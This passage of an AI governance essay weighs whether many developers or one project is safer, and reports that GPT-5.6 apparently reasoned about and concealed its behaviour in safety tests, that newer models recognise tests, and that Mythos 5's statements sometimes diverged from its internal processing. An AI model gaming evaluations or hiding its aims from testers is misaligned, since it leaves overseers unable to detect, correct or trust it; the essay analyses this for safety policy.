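So far, dangerous models have produced failures that someone could find, but a model that can detect when people are testing it may not. Callahan reports in *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway* that three outside testers found evidence that GPT-5.6 reasoned about its safety tests and concealed its behaviour in them. The model still passed a voluntary US government review in June 2026 and went on sale in July.

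Newer models seem to notice tests more often. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention that it might be in a test. Mythos 5 also recognised tests, but its written reasoning did not always mention them. OpenAI listed models' awareness of tests as a limitation of its GPT-6 Astra results, and said that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

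Anthropic's checks before releasing Mythos 5 found milder failures of the same kind as the break-ins, but didn't show how severe such failures could be. After the disclosures, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment in its models would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", before it could use what it had learned to reduce that risk.

If models can hide their faults, good behaviour at many developers is weak evidence of safety. Suppose there is a 10% probability that a training method used by five developers gives models dangerous aims. If such models have a 50% chance of misbehaving visibly at each developer, and all five developers see nothing wrong, the probability of dangerous aims falls to 0.3%. If that chance is only 5%, five clean records lower the probability to 7.9%, compared with 9.5% after one. The other four developers then add little evidence but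 create a false sense of security.

A varied field could still help, because a fault that is well hidden in one developer's model may be visible in another's. Developers could also look for hidden aims directly instead of waiting for failures. Anthropic's study of Mythos 5's internal workings found weak evidence that the model's statements sometimes did not match its internal processing. A single leader could also do such research, and would be under less pressure to release the model before the research was finished.

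Testing before release also misses harm that happens earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued after the Hugging Face break-in that a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. OpenAI has since added an alignment check that a model must pass before staff can use it. But developers can't check a model until it exists, so every developer that trains one still takes on some of the risk.

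### When the balance could reverse

Davidson thought the dangers of having many developers could outweigh the benefits once AI is superhuman, because a single failure could then end the world. He gave no date for this change and did not say how anyone would recognise it.

Extra developers could add more danger than knowledge by bringing the first catastrophe sooner without adding lessons before it. Suppose that one failure in 1,000 is catastrophic and the rest are instructive. On average, people will see 999 instructive failures before the first catastrophe, however many developers there are. Five developers would reach it about five times sooner than one, with a fifth of the time to act on each lesson. If one failure in ten is catastrophic, the average falls to nine instructive failures.

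Extra developers therefore help only if people use the early lessons to make later failures rarer or less harmful. They can do this while models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, because they can survive many mistakes. The 2026 break-ins happened at this stage and did limited damage.

Small failures would stop being a good guide to large ones if a model behaved well only until it could succeed at something drastic, or if one generation were so much stronger than the last that it could do things nobody had tested for. In either case, developers could still be recording plenty of ordinary mistakes, such as deleted files and invented facts, but they would learn little from them about the chance of a catastrophe.

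Even if extra developers add more danger than knowledge, a single project would not automatically be safer. Forethought thinks the crucial time to slow down or pause is between human-level and superintelligent AI, and that racing makes this harder. But a government that had merged its developers to beat China might find it politically harder to slow down, even with a longer lead. In that case, several developers under a binding limit on how fast they advance could be safer than a single project that is rushing.

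Governments would need to have their preferred arrangement for that stage in place beforehand, because merging companies or agreeing on an enforceable limit could take longer than the three months in Gan's scenario. Waiting for proof that extra developers had begun to add more danger than knowledge would be risky, because that proof might be the first irreversible failure.
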